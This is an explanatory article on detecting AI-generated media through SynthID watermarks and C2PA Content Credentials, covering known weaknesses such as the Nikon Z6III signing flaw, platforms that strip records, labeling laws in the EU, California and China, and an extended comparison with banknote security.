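If Google published the decoder, journalists and platforms could check files without uploading them or depending on Google's service, but attackers could study it too. Gowal and colleagues think the watermark is particularly easy to remove once the networks are public, and that the designers of an open system should worry more about forgery. They also warn that releasing one version could help attackers against similar versions that remain secret.

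As a compromise, Google lets anyone ask for a result but keeps the decoder on its servers. Keeping the whole system inside the company would be safer, but the public could not check anything. Central banks similarly keep some banknote security features secret, but the public can't submit notes to the banks' machines.

Under this compromise, users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, asked Google for an alternative but got none. The site also limits the number of checks per day, bans bulk checking by software and keeps a record derived from each upload for 24 hours. The daily limits make some attacks harder, but a newsroom may not want to upload a confidential video, and a social media platform can't check every post by hand. OpenAI does offer an API that lets other companies check files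 for OpenAI's own marks.

Fairoze, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, proved that a watermark can in principle have a public detector and still be hard to remove or forge. They also concluded that nobody could build some parts of it without a major advance in deep learning. Three of the five researchers worked on SynthID, so Google's choice of a secret decoder probably reflects what they thought was feasible as well as the company's interest in controlling its own service.

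### Generators that leave the mark out

A generated picture may never have had a watermark to remove. Developers of open-weight models, such as Stable Diffusion, publish the trained network so that people can run it on their own computers. SynthID adds its mark in a separate step after the picture is finished, so anyone who runs the model themselves can skip that step.

Some other watermarks are part of the generation process, which makes them harder to skip. Gowal and colleagues rejected this approach for SynthID because a watermark tied to one generator would need its own detector or a more complicated shared one. It also wouldn't fully prevent people from skipping the watermark, since anyone who has the network's weights can change them.

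A faker can avoid the SynthID watermark without an open-weight model by choosing a generator that doesn't use it, which takes less skill than removing the mark. The four companies listed on the detector's front page don't include the makers of Midjourney or Grok Imagine.

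## Content Credentials and signed records of origin

A company can mark the output of its own generator, but it can't make anyone else do the same. Marking genuine recordings avoids this problem. If a camera signs its photographs, people can recognize them without knowing anything about the generators fakers use, and making a generator more realistic doesn't make the signature easier to forge.

Content Credentials is the main system for keeping signed records of a file's origin and edits. A standards body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), writes the specification. AI companies attach the same kind of record to their output to disclose that a generator made it.

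### One photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports Content Credentials. The camera computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that a fixed formula produces from the data. SHA-256, one of the formulas in the standard, always gives 256 bits, whether the input is a sentence or a long video. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. With a period at the end of the sentence, the hash begins ef537f25. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so the chance that a different photograph has the same one is negligible.

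The camera also writes a list of statements, called assertions, which can include when it took the picture. C2PA's technical specification (2026) requires one of them to contain the hash of the file. The camera then hashes each assertion, collects those hashes in a document called the claim, and signs the claim.

Signing uses a private key, which stays secret, to make signatures and a public key, which anyone can use, to check them. In a toy version of RSA, one of the signature methods the standard allows, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the claim's hash is 2. "Mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33.

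signature = 2⁷ mod 33 = 29

check: 29³ mod 33 = 2

The check gives back the hash, so the signature is valid. If somebody altered the claim and its hash became 5, the check would still give 2, and the mismatch would reveal the change. Signing the altered claim would require the private key. Anyone could work out the key in this example by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and the method relies on the assumption that nobody can factor them.

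The signature alone shows only that somebody with a certain private key signed the claim. A certificate connects the key to a known signer, such as a camera maker, and a certificate authority signs the certificate. The software that checks records, called a validator, has a list of trusted authorities. If the signer's certificate leads back to one of them, the record counts as "trusted". A forger can create a pair of keys and sign a fake, but without such a certificate the record can be at most "valid", meaning that its signature, hashes and dates are in order.

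The photographer now crops the picture in an editing program, so the camera's hash no longer matches the file. If the program supports Content Credentials, it first checks the camera's record. It then adds a second record that lists the crop and a new hash, signs it with its own key and keeps the camera's record as history. When a newspaper resizes the picture for its website, its software adds a third record.

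A reader's validator can fully check only the newest record. According to C2PA's explainer, the earlier versions of the picture usually aren't in the file, so nobody can compare them with their hashes again. The file contains only the result of the check each program made at the time. The reader is therefore trusting the editing program and the newspaper's software as well as the camera.

### What a validator can and cannot establish

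| What happens to the published photograph | What the validator finds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The record is valid and trusted |
| One pixel changes | The file no longer matches its hash |
| Someone changes the date in the record | That assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim |
| Someone changes the date and updates the hash in the claim | The claim no longer matches the signature |
| Someone substitutes a record signed with an uncertified key | The record is valid but not trusted |
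| Someone deletes the record | There is nothing to check |

The hash can't cover the whole file, because the record is usually stored in the file and doesn't exist yet when the camera computes the hash. The camera therefore leaves part of the file out of the hash. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security critique of the standard, objects that validators may not notice changes in the excluded part and argues that they should detect a change to any bit. The specification tells signers to ensure that such changes can't affect how software interprets the file. The weakness probably matters less for the picture than for other information stored alongside it.

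A trusted record shows who signed the file and that the protected parts haven't changed since, but not that a flood in the picture was real or happened in the place named in the caption. The specification separates statements the signer vouches for from those it only passes on, such as information a person typed in. A trusted record could therefore contain a false caption, protected against tampering, that the signer, such as a camera maker or newspaper, never vouched for.

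C2PA acknowledges that its records can't establish whether content is true, but *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* says that promotional material and some advocates have overstated what the system does. The explainer gives this criticism some support, because it describes the badge users see as a signal that a file is "authentic and intact" but defines authenticity as a set of facts that nobody has tampered with. Most people who see "authentic" on a picture of a flood will think the flood happened.

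### A camera pointed at a screen

A faker can also display an AI-generated picture on a good monitor and photograph it with a signing camera. The camera did take the photograph, so its record is accurate and every check succeeds.

According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, its technology can use depth measurements to verify that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject instead of a flat image on a screen. Making an AI picture sharper doesn't help it pass this test, because the picture is still flat. But a genuine photograph of a poster or a document would presumably fail too, and a staged scene would pass. As of December 2026, the service covers still images but not video.

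Some camera apps for journalists and human rights workers look for signs that a photo was taken of a screen or another picture. If these checks rely on visible traces of the screen, such as its grid of pixels, they are artifact-based detectors and could get worse as screens improve.

### Nikon's faulty camera

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released firmware 2.00 for its Z6III camera, which Nikon said was its first product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service. The service adds C2PA records to photographs. About a week later, a user found a serious flaw in the service.

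According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, the user Adam Horshack showed that the Nikon Z6 III's multiple-exposure function, which combines several pictures into one, could bypass the authenticity check, so the camera would sign a picture it hadn't properly captured. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes the signed fake as an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image rather than a photograph of one on a screen.

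Nobody had to break the hash or the signature method. The fault was in the software that decided what the camera should sign.

Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service. It later told users that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to an email in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. PetaPixel reported that the suspension only stopped people from installing new certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which would remove the certificate.

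Revocation didn't fully solve the problem either. PetaPixel found that online validators still accepted pictures from cameras with revoked certificates, even though C2PA's software kit included code for checking revocation. A columnist in heise online's *Photo news* agreed with PetaPixel that Nikon could not solve this alone. Nikon could withdraw its certificates, but other organizations ran the validators.

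The January 2026 specification still allows a validator to skip the online check. The reason is privacy, since asking an authority about a certificate can reveal which file somebody is examining. The result for a photograph also depends on whether its record includes a trusted time-stamp, a signed statement from an outside service that the signature existed at a certain time. Under the specification's rules, a record from a revoked certificate fares as follows:

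| Time-stamp in the record | Validator checks for revocation | Validator skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Before the revocation | Accepted | Accepted |
| After the revocation | Rejected | Accepted |
| None | Rejected | Accepted until the certificate expires |

Revocation affects a genuine photograph and a fake in the same way if they have the same kind of time-stamp. It would invalidate a news photographer's genuine pictures along with any forgeries if Nikon's records had no time-stamps, but leave both valid if the records had time-stamps from before the revocation. The time-stamp rule makes sense when someone steals a key, because pictures signed before the theft are still trustworthy. It works badly when the camera was faulty from the start, unless the issuer can date the revocation back to the camera's launch.

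Central banks have a similar problem when they improve a banknote while the old notes are still in use. The Z6III case was easier than most because the service was so new that few signed photographs could have existed.

### Platforms that discard the record

Most readers never get to check a file's signed record of origin because it is lost before the file reaches them. Many platforms discard the record when they process an upload, and a screenshot is a new file without the original's record.

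In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight major platforms. All eight removed the credentials, according to the Post's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, in a description that viewers had to open. A single video is a better test of how a platform handles credentials than of how well a detector works, because a platform probably processes similar uploads in the same way, while a detector's results vary from file to file.

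Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, ran a larger test of labeling. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33%. That rate doesn't measure how many records survived, because a platform can read a record, add a label and then discard the record, or recognize AI content in some other way.

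The GPT-Image-2 images in Ali's study, posted on X in April 2026, had also lost their records. Some records are lost before the file reaches a social media platform. The Decoder tested videos from OpenAI's Sora generator and found that the site's download button kept the record, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without one. A person needs no skill to remove a record this way and could easily do it by accident.

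A missing record is therefore weak evidence of anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls these records evidence of provenance when present and "silent when absent". C2PA's explainer is less clear. It answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, then adds that C2PA doesn't want unsigned media to be universally less trusted.

### Finding a lost record

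A hidden watermark can help recover a record that somebody has removed. The signer gives the record an identification code, stores a copy online and puts the code into the picture as a watermark. If a platform strips the record, software can read the code from the pixels and look up the copy. Parsons and Rosenthol (2024) presented a version of this in a web browser in *Content Credentials & the C2PA*. C2PA also allows lookup by a fingerprint, which stays similar when the picture changes slightly and doesn't require altering the pixels.

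The recovered record describes the original file, which may differ from the copy the reader sees. If a platform has compressed the picture, its hash won't match the one in the record, and the validator can't tell from the hash alone whether somebody also removed a person from the background. A small preview image stored in the record would help a reader notice large changes but might not show small ones.

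This approach also gives forgers a new target. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites research on fakes designed to match the watermark or fingerprint of a genuine file, so that a search returns the genuine file's record. Such a match could make a fake look better documented than an ordinary photograph.

A file's record of origin and its watermark can expose a fake when they conflict. If the record describes an unedited photograph but the pixels contain a generator's watermark, at least one of the two is misleading. Jia and colleagues point out that such a conflict gives a reviewer a concrete reason to investigate.

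### Who uses Content Credentials, and Apple's alternative

Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera with Content Credentials. Sony offers them on some cameras, and Adobe includes them in its Creative Cloud programs. Google (2025) built them into the Pixel 10's camera and photo-editing apps, using the phone's security chip to protect the signing keys. OpenAI attaches them to generated images and videos, and TikTok has adopted the standard and joined C2PA's steering committee.

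C2PA added support for live video and plain text documents in version 2.3 of its standard. In October 2026 the UK government announced a trial of signed records on some of its own content (Government Communications, *Content Credentials*). This is a good use for them because the government controls both the signing and the websites where people see the result.

In September 2026, Apple introduced Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max that doesn't use C2PA. Apple (2026) argues that signing a picture after the phone's software has processed it is too late, because an attacker could already have replaced the pixels. It also criticizes C2PA's chain of edits, because a compromised program anywhere in the chain could mislead viewers, who would have no way to notice.

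Apple's system works in two stages:

1. The camera sensor signs the raw pixels before the rest of the phone receives them. This produces what Apple calls a secure digital negative, which includes signed limits on when the sensor captured it.
2. If the photographer chooses, Apple's servers check the negative, turn it into a viewable picture and sign the result.

The phone collects a time-stamp about every 15 minutes on average. A time-stamp collected before a picture is taken sets the earliest time it could have been taken, and one collected afterward sets the latest. A photograph taken between time-stamps from 2:00 and 2:15 must date from that quarter of an hour, even if somebody changes the phone's clock.

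Signing at the sensor should protect against a flaw like Nikon's, since a picture loaded from elsewhere would lack the sensor's signature. It doesn't by itself prevent somebody from photographing a screen, as developers objected in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Gregory (2026) notes in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that Apple uses a secret AI model to check for raw data its sensors shouldn't produce, but hasn't said whether the model also checks for signs of a photographed screen.

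Gregory, who works at the human rights group WITNESS, helped develop C2PA's guiding principles but praises Apple's approach to security and privacy. Apple briefed Gregory before the launch. Every finished reference image has the same Apple signature, so an outsider can't tell whether two came from the same phone. Apple can still revoke all the images from a suspect sensor without revealing who took them. Nikon, by contrast, revoked every certificate it had issued.

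Apple's system requires everyone to rely on one company. InfoQ reports that some developers questioned a promise of anonymity that depends on Apple's own cloud. Apple says that even its staff can't see the pictures on those servers. A C2PA record, by contrast, can come from any certified maker and can show how a newspaper edited the picture. With Apple's system, a reader has to compare the edited picture with the reference image.

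### Replacing a weakened signature method

A signature method can fail if somebody finds a fast way to work out private keys. C2PA's specification allows seven methods from three families, and a large enough quantum computer could break them all. C2PA plans to add ML-DSA, a newer family designed to resist such machines, once common cryptographic software supports it.

Validators follow lists of allowed and deprecated methods and reject anything on neither list, so C2PA can add a replacement, deprecate the old method and eventually remove it without redesigning the rest of the record. Camera makers would still have to issue updates, and some owners would never install them.

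Existing photographs are harder to protect, because their old signatures don't change. Somebody who worked out a camera's private key in 2035 could sign a new fake and date it 2026. A trusted time-stamp from 2026 would distinguish the real photograph from the fake, provided the time-stamp's own signature method was still secure.

### Privacy

A signed record of origin can help readers trust a photograph, but it may also help someone identify the photographer. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from a WITNESS report in which a documentary filmmaker wants to send journalists footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. Her distribution partners require software that supports C2PA, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. The footage could therefore reveal her identity even though she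 never used AI.

C2PA replies its core specification doesn't require anyone's identity, and names belong to optional extensions. Later software can remove some assertions from earlier records while leaving the rest of the history in place, but it can't remove the list of edits or the file's hash. A camera's certificate could link several pictures to one device without naming anyone. Google avoided this on the Pixel 10 by managing certificates so that nobody can connect a photograph to its owner's other photographs.

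So the standard permits a private design but doesn't guarantee one. The filmmaker in the WITNESS scenario would need to know what her software records before sending the footage, and most people don't inspect a file's hidden data.

### Who chooses the trusted signers

Validators must include C2PA's list of trusted authorities, so C2PA has a large say in whose records people will believe. Its conformance program certifies the products that create records, the validators and the certificate authorities. Companies that sell such products also help run C2PA, including Sony, which is its co-chair. A small human rights group that writes its own camera app might worry that its footage will look less trustworthy than a picture from a Sony camera.

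C2PA replies that the standard is free to use. According to its white paper (C2PA, 2025), any certificate authority that meets the requirements can join the list. Validators may also use other lists, such as one from the IPTC, a news industry standards body, and users can add individual signers themselves.

These options work well for a newsroom that knows the group and can add its certificate. They help much less when the footage reaches the public. Few people will change a validator's settings, so for most viewers, whether the footage appears as trusted depends on the default list.

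## How far the banknote comparison holds for media

A central bank never has to apply to join a list of trusted signers. Each currency has one authority that decides what a genuine note looks like, and a note from anyone else is worthless. Nobody has that power over photographs or recordings, and the two cases differ in five ways that affect how well marks work:

| | Banknotes | Images, video and audio |
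|---|---|---|
| Number of issuers | One authority per currency | Camera makers, AI companies and anyone who runs a generator at home |
| What carries a mark | Every genuine note | Some genuine recordings and some AI output |
| Refusing a suspect item | Usually cheap | Often too late, or costly if the item is real |
| Replacing old items | Slow but possible | Not possible for copies already online |
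| Return to the issuer | Routine, through banks | Rare |

American paper money before the Civil War is a closer parallel to today's media. Most kinds of fake didn't imitate any of the thousands of genuine designs, much as a deepfake usually doesn't imitate a particular photograph. The federal government helped by reducing the number of designs. Nobody can do that with photographs, but companies can agree on a few kinds of mark, as Google and its SynthID partners have done.

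It is also harder to decide which pictures need a mark. A note either came from the central bank or didn't, but a photograph can be real except for one corner that somebody filled in with AI.

Refusal works for cash because notes of the same value are interchangeable. A cashier who doubts a $100 note can ask for a different one, which delays an honest customer only briefly. An editor who doubts a photograph of an explosion can decline to publish it, but there may be no other photograph to use instead. On social media, people have usually seen a picture before they start to doubt it, so it is too late to refuse it.

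The United States has redesigned its modern notes several times but never recalled the old ones, whereas the Bank of England does withdraw old designs. Its paper £20 and £50 notes stopped being legal tender after September 30, 2022. Even without a recall, notes wear out and banks return them to the central bank, but digital files don't degrade with use, and any copy can be copied again.

When notes return to the central bank, its machines check them and remove the counterfeits. These checks also let central banks report the number of counterfeits per million notes. Nobody collects all pictures to check them, so nobody knows what share is fake, and a debunked picture can keep circulating.

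### What a missing mark shows

How suspicious a missing trusted record of origin is depends mostly on the share of genuine files that have one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 files are fake, and none of the fakes has such a record. If 1% of the 900 genuine files have one, 891 genuine files and 100 fakes lack a record. A file without a record therefore has about a 10% chance of being fake, roughly the same as before anyone checked.

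| Genuine files with a record | Unsigned genuine files | Unsigned fakes | Chance that an unsigned file is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 891 | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 92% |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 100% |

If *c* is the coverage, meaning the share of genuine files that have a record, a missing record multiplies the odds that a file is fake by 1/(1 − *c*). This factor is about 1.01 at 1% coverage, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Most of the benefit therefore comes as coverage approaches 100%.

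Counterfeits are so rare that a banknote without a watermark is probably fake only if almost every genuine note has one. In 2025, there were 14 counterfeit euro notes per million genuine ones. Even if every counterfeit lacked a watermark, a note without one would be more likely fake than genuine only if fewer than 14 in a million genuine notes also lacked it. A central bank can aim for that standard because it controls the printing and destroys its misprints.

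For media, the relevant coverage is the share of files that still have their record when somebody checks. If 90% of genuine files started with a record but only a fifth of those records survived posting, coverage would be 18%, and an unsigned file would have about a 12% chance of being fake. This chance also falls when fakes are rarer. With 10 fakes in 1,000 files instead of 100, an unsigned file would have only a 9% chance of being fake, even at 90% coverage.

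Marks on AI output work the opposite way from security features on banknotes, since a missing mark makes a file more likely to be genuine. Suppose half of 1,000 files are synthetic and no genuine file carries an AI mark. If 18% of the synthetic files carry a mark, the figure for SynthID in one sample of images from X, then 410 synthetic files and all 500 genuine ones are unmarked. The probability that an unmarked file is synthetic is then 410/910, or about 45%. If 90% of the synthetic files carry a mark, the probability falls to 50/550, or about 9%.

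That 9% would be reassuring if the unmarked files were a random sample of AI output, but people who want to deceive have a reason to choose generators that add no mark. Say 450 of the 500 synthetic files are harmless and 90% of those carry marks, while the other 50 are meant to deceive and only 20% of those do. This gives:

| | All files | Files with no mark |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 500 | 500 |
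| Harmless synthetic | 450 | 45 |
| Deceptive synthetic | 50 | 40 |
| Share that is synthetic | 50% | 15% |
| Share that is deceptive | 5% | 7% |

In this example, an unmarked file is much less likely to be synthetic than a file picked at random, but slightly more likely to be a deceptive fake. The numbers are invented, but the same thing will happen whenever most harmless AI pictures carry a mark and most deceptive ones don't. A viewer would therefore be wrong to treat "no AI mark" as "safe".

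### Creating issuers by law

Voluntary marking is unlikely to reach 90% coverage, so lawmakers have begun to require marking. These laws in effect make AI companies act as issuers.

| Law | Who must act | From |
|---|---|---|
| China's labeling measures | Online AI services and the platforms that carry their output | September 1, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of new generators | August 2, 2026 |
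| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generators already on the market by then | December 2, 2026 |
| California SB 942 | Providers of generators with over 1 million monthly users | August 2, 2026 |
| California AB 853 | Large platforms, and sites that offer generators for download | January 1, 2027 |
| California AB 853 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | January 1, 2028 |

#### The European Union

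Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The grace period for older systems has just ended (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Article 50(4) separately requires businesses and other professional users to label deepfakes visibly.

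The Act doesn't prescribe a method, but a voluntary code of practice published on June 10, 2026, gives more detail. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), providers who sign the code must mark most images, video and audio with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They must also give people a way to check for the marks, generally free of charge. When their system transforms a file, they must also try to keep any metadata marks already in it, according to IPTC (2026).

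Checking every company's detector in turn would be tedious. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes the code's remedy, which signatories must have in place by February 2, 2027. One option is a publicly readable "signpost" in the file that identifies which detector to use. Another is a single detector that several companies run together.

The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The makers of Midjourney and Grok Imagine aren't on the list. The law still applies to companies that don't sign, and they have to show that their own methods are good enough.

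The EU's plans for detection may be hard to reconcile with keeping watermarks secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) call for standard detection methods that any third party can implement, ideally on the user's own device. Google, for example, keeps SynthID's decoder secret. For now, the guidelines allow providers to use their own detectors, and the Act requires only what is technically feasible. According to Freshfields, the code also guarantees fact-checkers, journalists and independent researchers free checks without volume limits. Google's public detector has a daily limit, so Google will need to give these groups some other access.

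The guidelines also specify which edits need a mark. Removing red-eye or dust spots with AI doesn't need one, but removing a person does if it changes what the picture means. If companies follow these rules, fewer real photographs should get an AI mark because of a trivial edit.

#### California

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) requires visible and machine-readable disclosures and a public detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Users can choose whether to add the visible label, but providers must include the hidden one. The law covers images, video and audio but not text, as the National Law Review notes.

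AB 853, a 2025 amendment, extends the law beyond AI companies. From 2027, large online platforms must check whether posts contain provenance data in a widely adopted format, according to the bill's summary in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*. They also may not knowingly strip that data where keeping it is technically feasible, which addresses one of the main ways signed records get lost. The EU guidelines only "strongly" encourage platforms to preserve marks.

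California is also the only one of the three to legislate for marks on genuine recordings. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users embed a hidden mark in what they record, and this option will be on by default, according to GovBuddy's *AB 853* (2025). The rule should eventually increase the share of genuine files that carry a mark, but it exempts devices already on sale before 2028.

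#### China

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content require visible labels on many kinds of AI output and hidden labels in the metadata. They encourage but do not require watermarks. A user can ask for a file without the visible label but must accept responsibility for labeling it. The service must then keep a log for at least six months.

Platforms must check uploads and sort the synthetic ones into three groups. A file with a hidden label counts as AI-generated, and one that its user declares synthetic counts as possibly AI-generated. A file with neither counts as suspected AI-generated if the platform finds a visible label or other traces of generation. Because of this last group, a system built on marks still relies partly on artifact-based detection, since a platform has little other evidence when the generator added no label and the user declared nothing.

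#### Open models and foreign services

An open-source license doesn't exempt an AI system from Article 50. The duty to mark output applies to a company that builds a public image app on a model, but not to one that publishes only the model. An early draft of the EU code suggested training marks into the weights of open models, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, but the final version is less strict about marking at the model level. Black Forest Labs, which publishes the Flux models, has signed the code anyway.

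The guidelines exempt people who make deepfakes in a purely personal capacity from the labeling rule, even if they post them on social media. If somebody downloads a model, runs it at home and posts the result, there may be nobody with a duty under Article 50 to mark it. Other laws, such as those on fraud, would still apply.

California tries to reach open models through the sites that distribute them. From 2027, these sites may not knowingly offer a generator that fails to add the required marks, but a person who has downloaded the software can still delete the code that adds them. SB 942 also requires providers to revoke a generator's license within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the marking, though this doesn't remove the model from anyone's computer.

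In China, a service built on an open model must label its output like any other service. The measures also require users to declare synthetic content when they post it, so they cover files people make at home, as long as users declare them or the platform detects them.

Central banks ran into a similar problem with image-editing software. In *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security*, Murdoch and Laurie (2004) discuss a 2003 EU proposal to require anti-counterfeiting technology in any product that could capture or manipulate images for counterfeiting. They asked whether that would include GIMP, a free image editor, or even the core of the Linux operating system. The detection code was secret, so much open-source software couldn't include it, and if it had been public, counterfeiters could have removed it. Murdoch and Laurie added that this might not matter if the aim was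 to stop only casual counterfeiters. Similarly, a law that people can evade by using open models may still lead to marks on most of the AI pictures people make.

All three laws cover foreign companies. The EU's applies to providers anywhere if they offer their system in the EU or its output is used there, although incidental or unforeseeable use isn't enough on its own. California's depends on whether people in the state can use the service. China's applies to services for the public in China, and regulators can have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules. Large companies that want customers in these places have a good reason to comply. A small service with no staff or assets there has much less reason, and the EU and California may have trouble collecting a fine from it.

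### A signature for every sheet of paper

Even a universal marking law couldn't give a file one property that every banknote has. Haist and Tiziani (1998), in *Optical detection of random features for high security applications*, proposed using the random pattern of fibers in a note's paper, which is different in every note and extremely hard to copy. The central bank would:

1. Shine a light through a small area of the note and photograph the fibers under a microscope.
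2. Compress the picture and sign it with the bank's private key.
3. Print the picture and the signature on the note as a code.

To check the note, a machine would read the code, verify the signature with the bank's public key and photograph the fibers again. If the new picture didn't match the signed one, the note would be a fake. A forger could copy the printed code perfectly, but would also need paper with the same fibers in the same places.

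Haist and Tiziani tried the matching on German 5-mark notes, using the paper inside half of the letter B in "Bundesbank". The software recognized the right note even when it was badly wrinkled or had dirt and writing over the test area, and it found no match with other notes. They used other genuine notes as the "counterfeits", so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work against someone trying to reproduce the fibers. They estimated that two copies of the code would take up about 7% of the paper.

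The method doesn't depend on the central bank having better printing equipment than the forger, so it wouldn't weaken as forgers' printers improved. Anyone with the right machine could check a note without asking the bank. If the signed data included the denomination, the method would also catch a bleached $5 note with $100 printed on it.

Content Credentials use signatures in much the same way, but a file has nothing like the fibers, because it is only data and can be copied exactly. Copying is harmless in itself, since a copy of a true photograph is just as true. However, the signature only ties the record to the file, and without anything to tie the file to the scene, a picture of a screen can get a valid signature. A machine can photograph a note's fibers again to see if they match, while nobody can photograph last week's flood again to check a picture of it.

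A camera's closest equivalent to the fibers is the private key in its security chip, which is meant to be impossible to copy. But the chip signs whatever data it receives, as Nikon discovered. Murdoch and Laurie describe a similar weakness in physical documents, where a counterfeit made from original material usually can't be identified.

### Honest people with unmarked files

Murdoch and Laurie ended by warning that applying one field's assumptions to the other could have damaging consequences. The riskiest assumption to carry over from banknotes is that an unmarked item should be treated as suspect.

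A banknote has value because its issuer backs it, so a counterfeit is worthless however well made. A photograph's accuracy depends on what was in front of the camera, whether or not anyone signed it. Unlike a real banknote, a real photograph can also mislead people if its caption is false.

Treating unsigned files as fake would therefore hurt people who have done nothing wrong, and as coverage rises, it would hurt fewer of them but hurt each one more. At 90% coverage in the earlier example, a newsroom that rejected every unsigned file would reject all 100 fakes and 90 genuine files. At 99% coverage it would reject only 9 genuine files, but the people who sent them would be in a worse position because 92% of unsigned files would be fake.

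People with unsigned recordings will disproportionately be those who have old or cheap phones, or who removed the signed record because it could identify them. Somebody who films police violence in 2029 on a phone from 2025 may well have an unsigned video, and the officers' lawyers could point to the missing record. Nearly all photographs from before 2023 will also stay unsigned.

The strongest reply is that checkers can use a valid record as evidence that media is authentic without treating a missing record as proof that it is fake. They can judge everything else by other means, such as witnesses or other footage of the same event. That is the right policy for open platforms, but it gives up the main advantage of banknotes, where a missing feature is enough to show that a note is counterfeit.

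The comparison holds much better inside a closed system. Suppose an insurer accepts photographs of damaged cars only through its own app, which signs them. There is one issuer, and every acceptable photograph carries that issuer's mark. The insurer can refuse a suspect picture and ask for another, because the car is still there. It can also require customers to update the app, and every file comes back to it for checking. A customer without a suitable phone would need another way to claim, such as a visit from an inspector.
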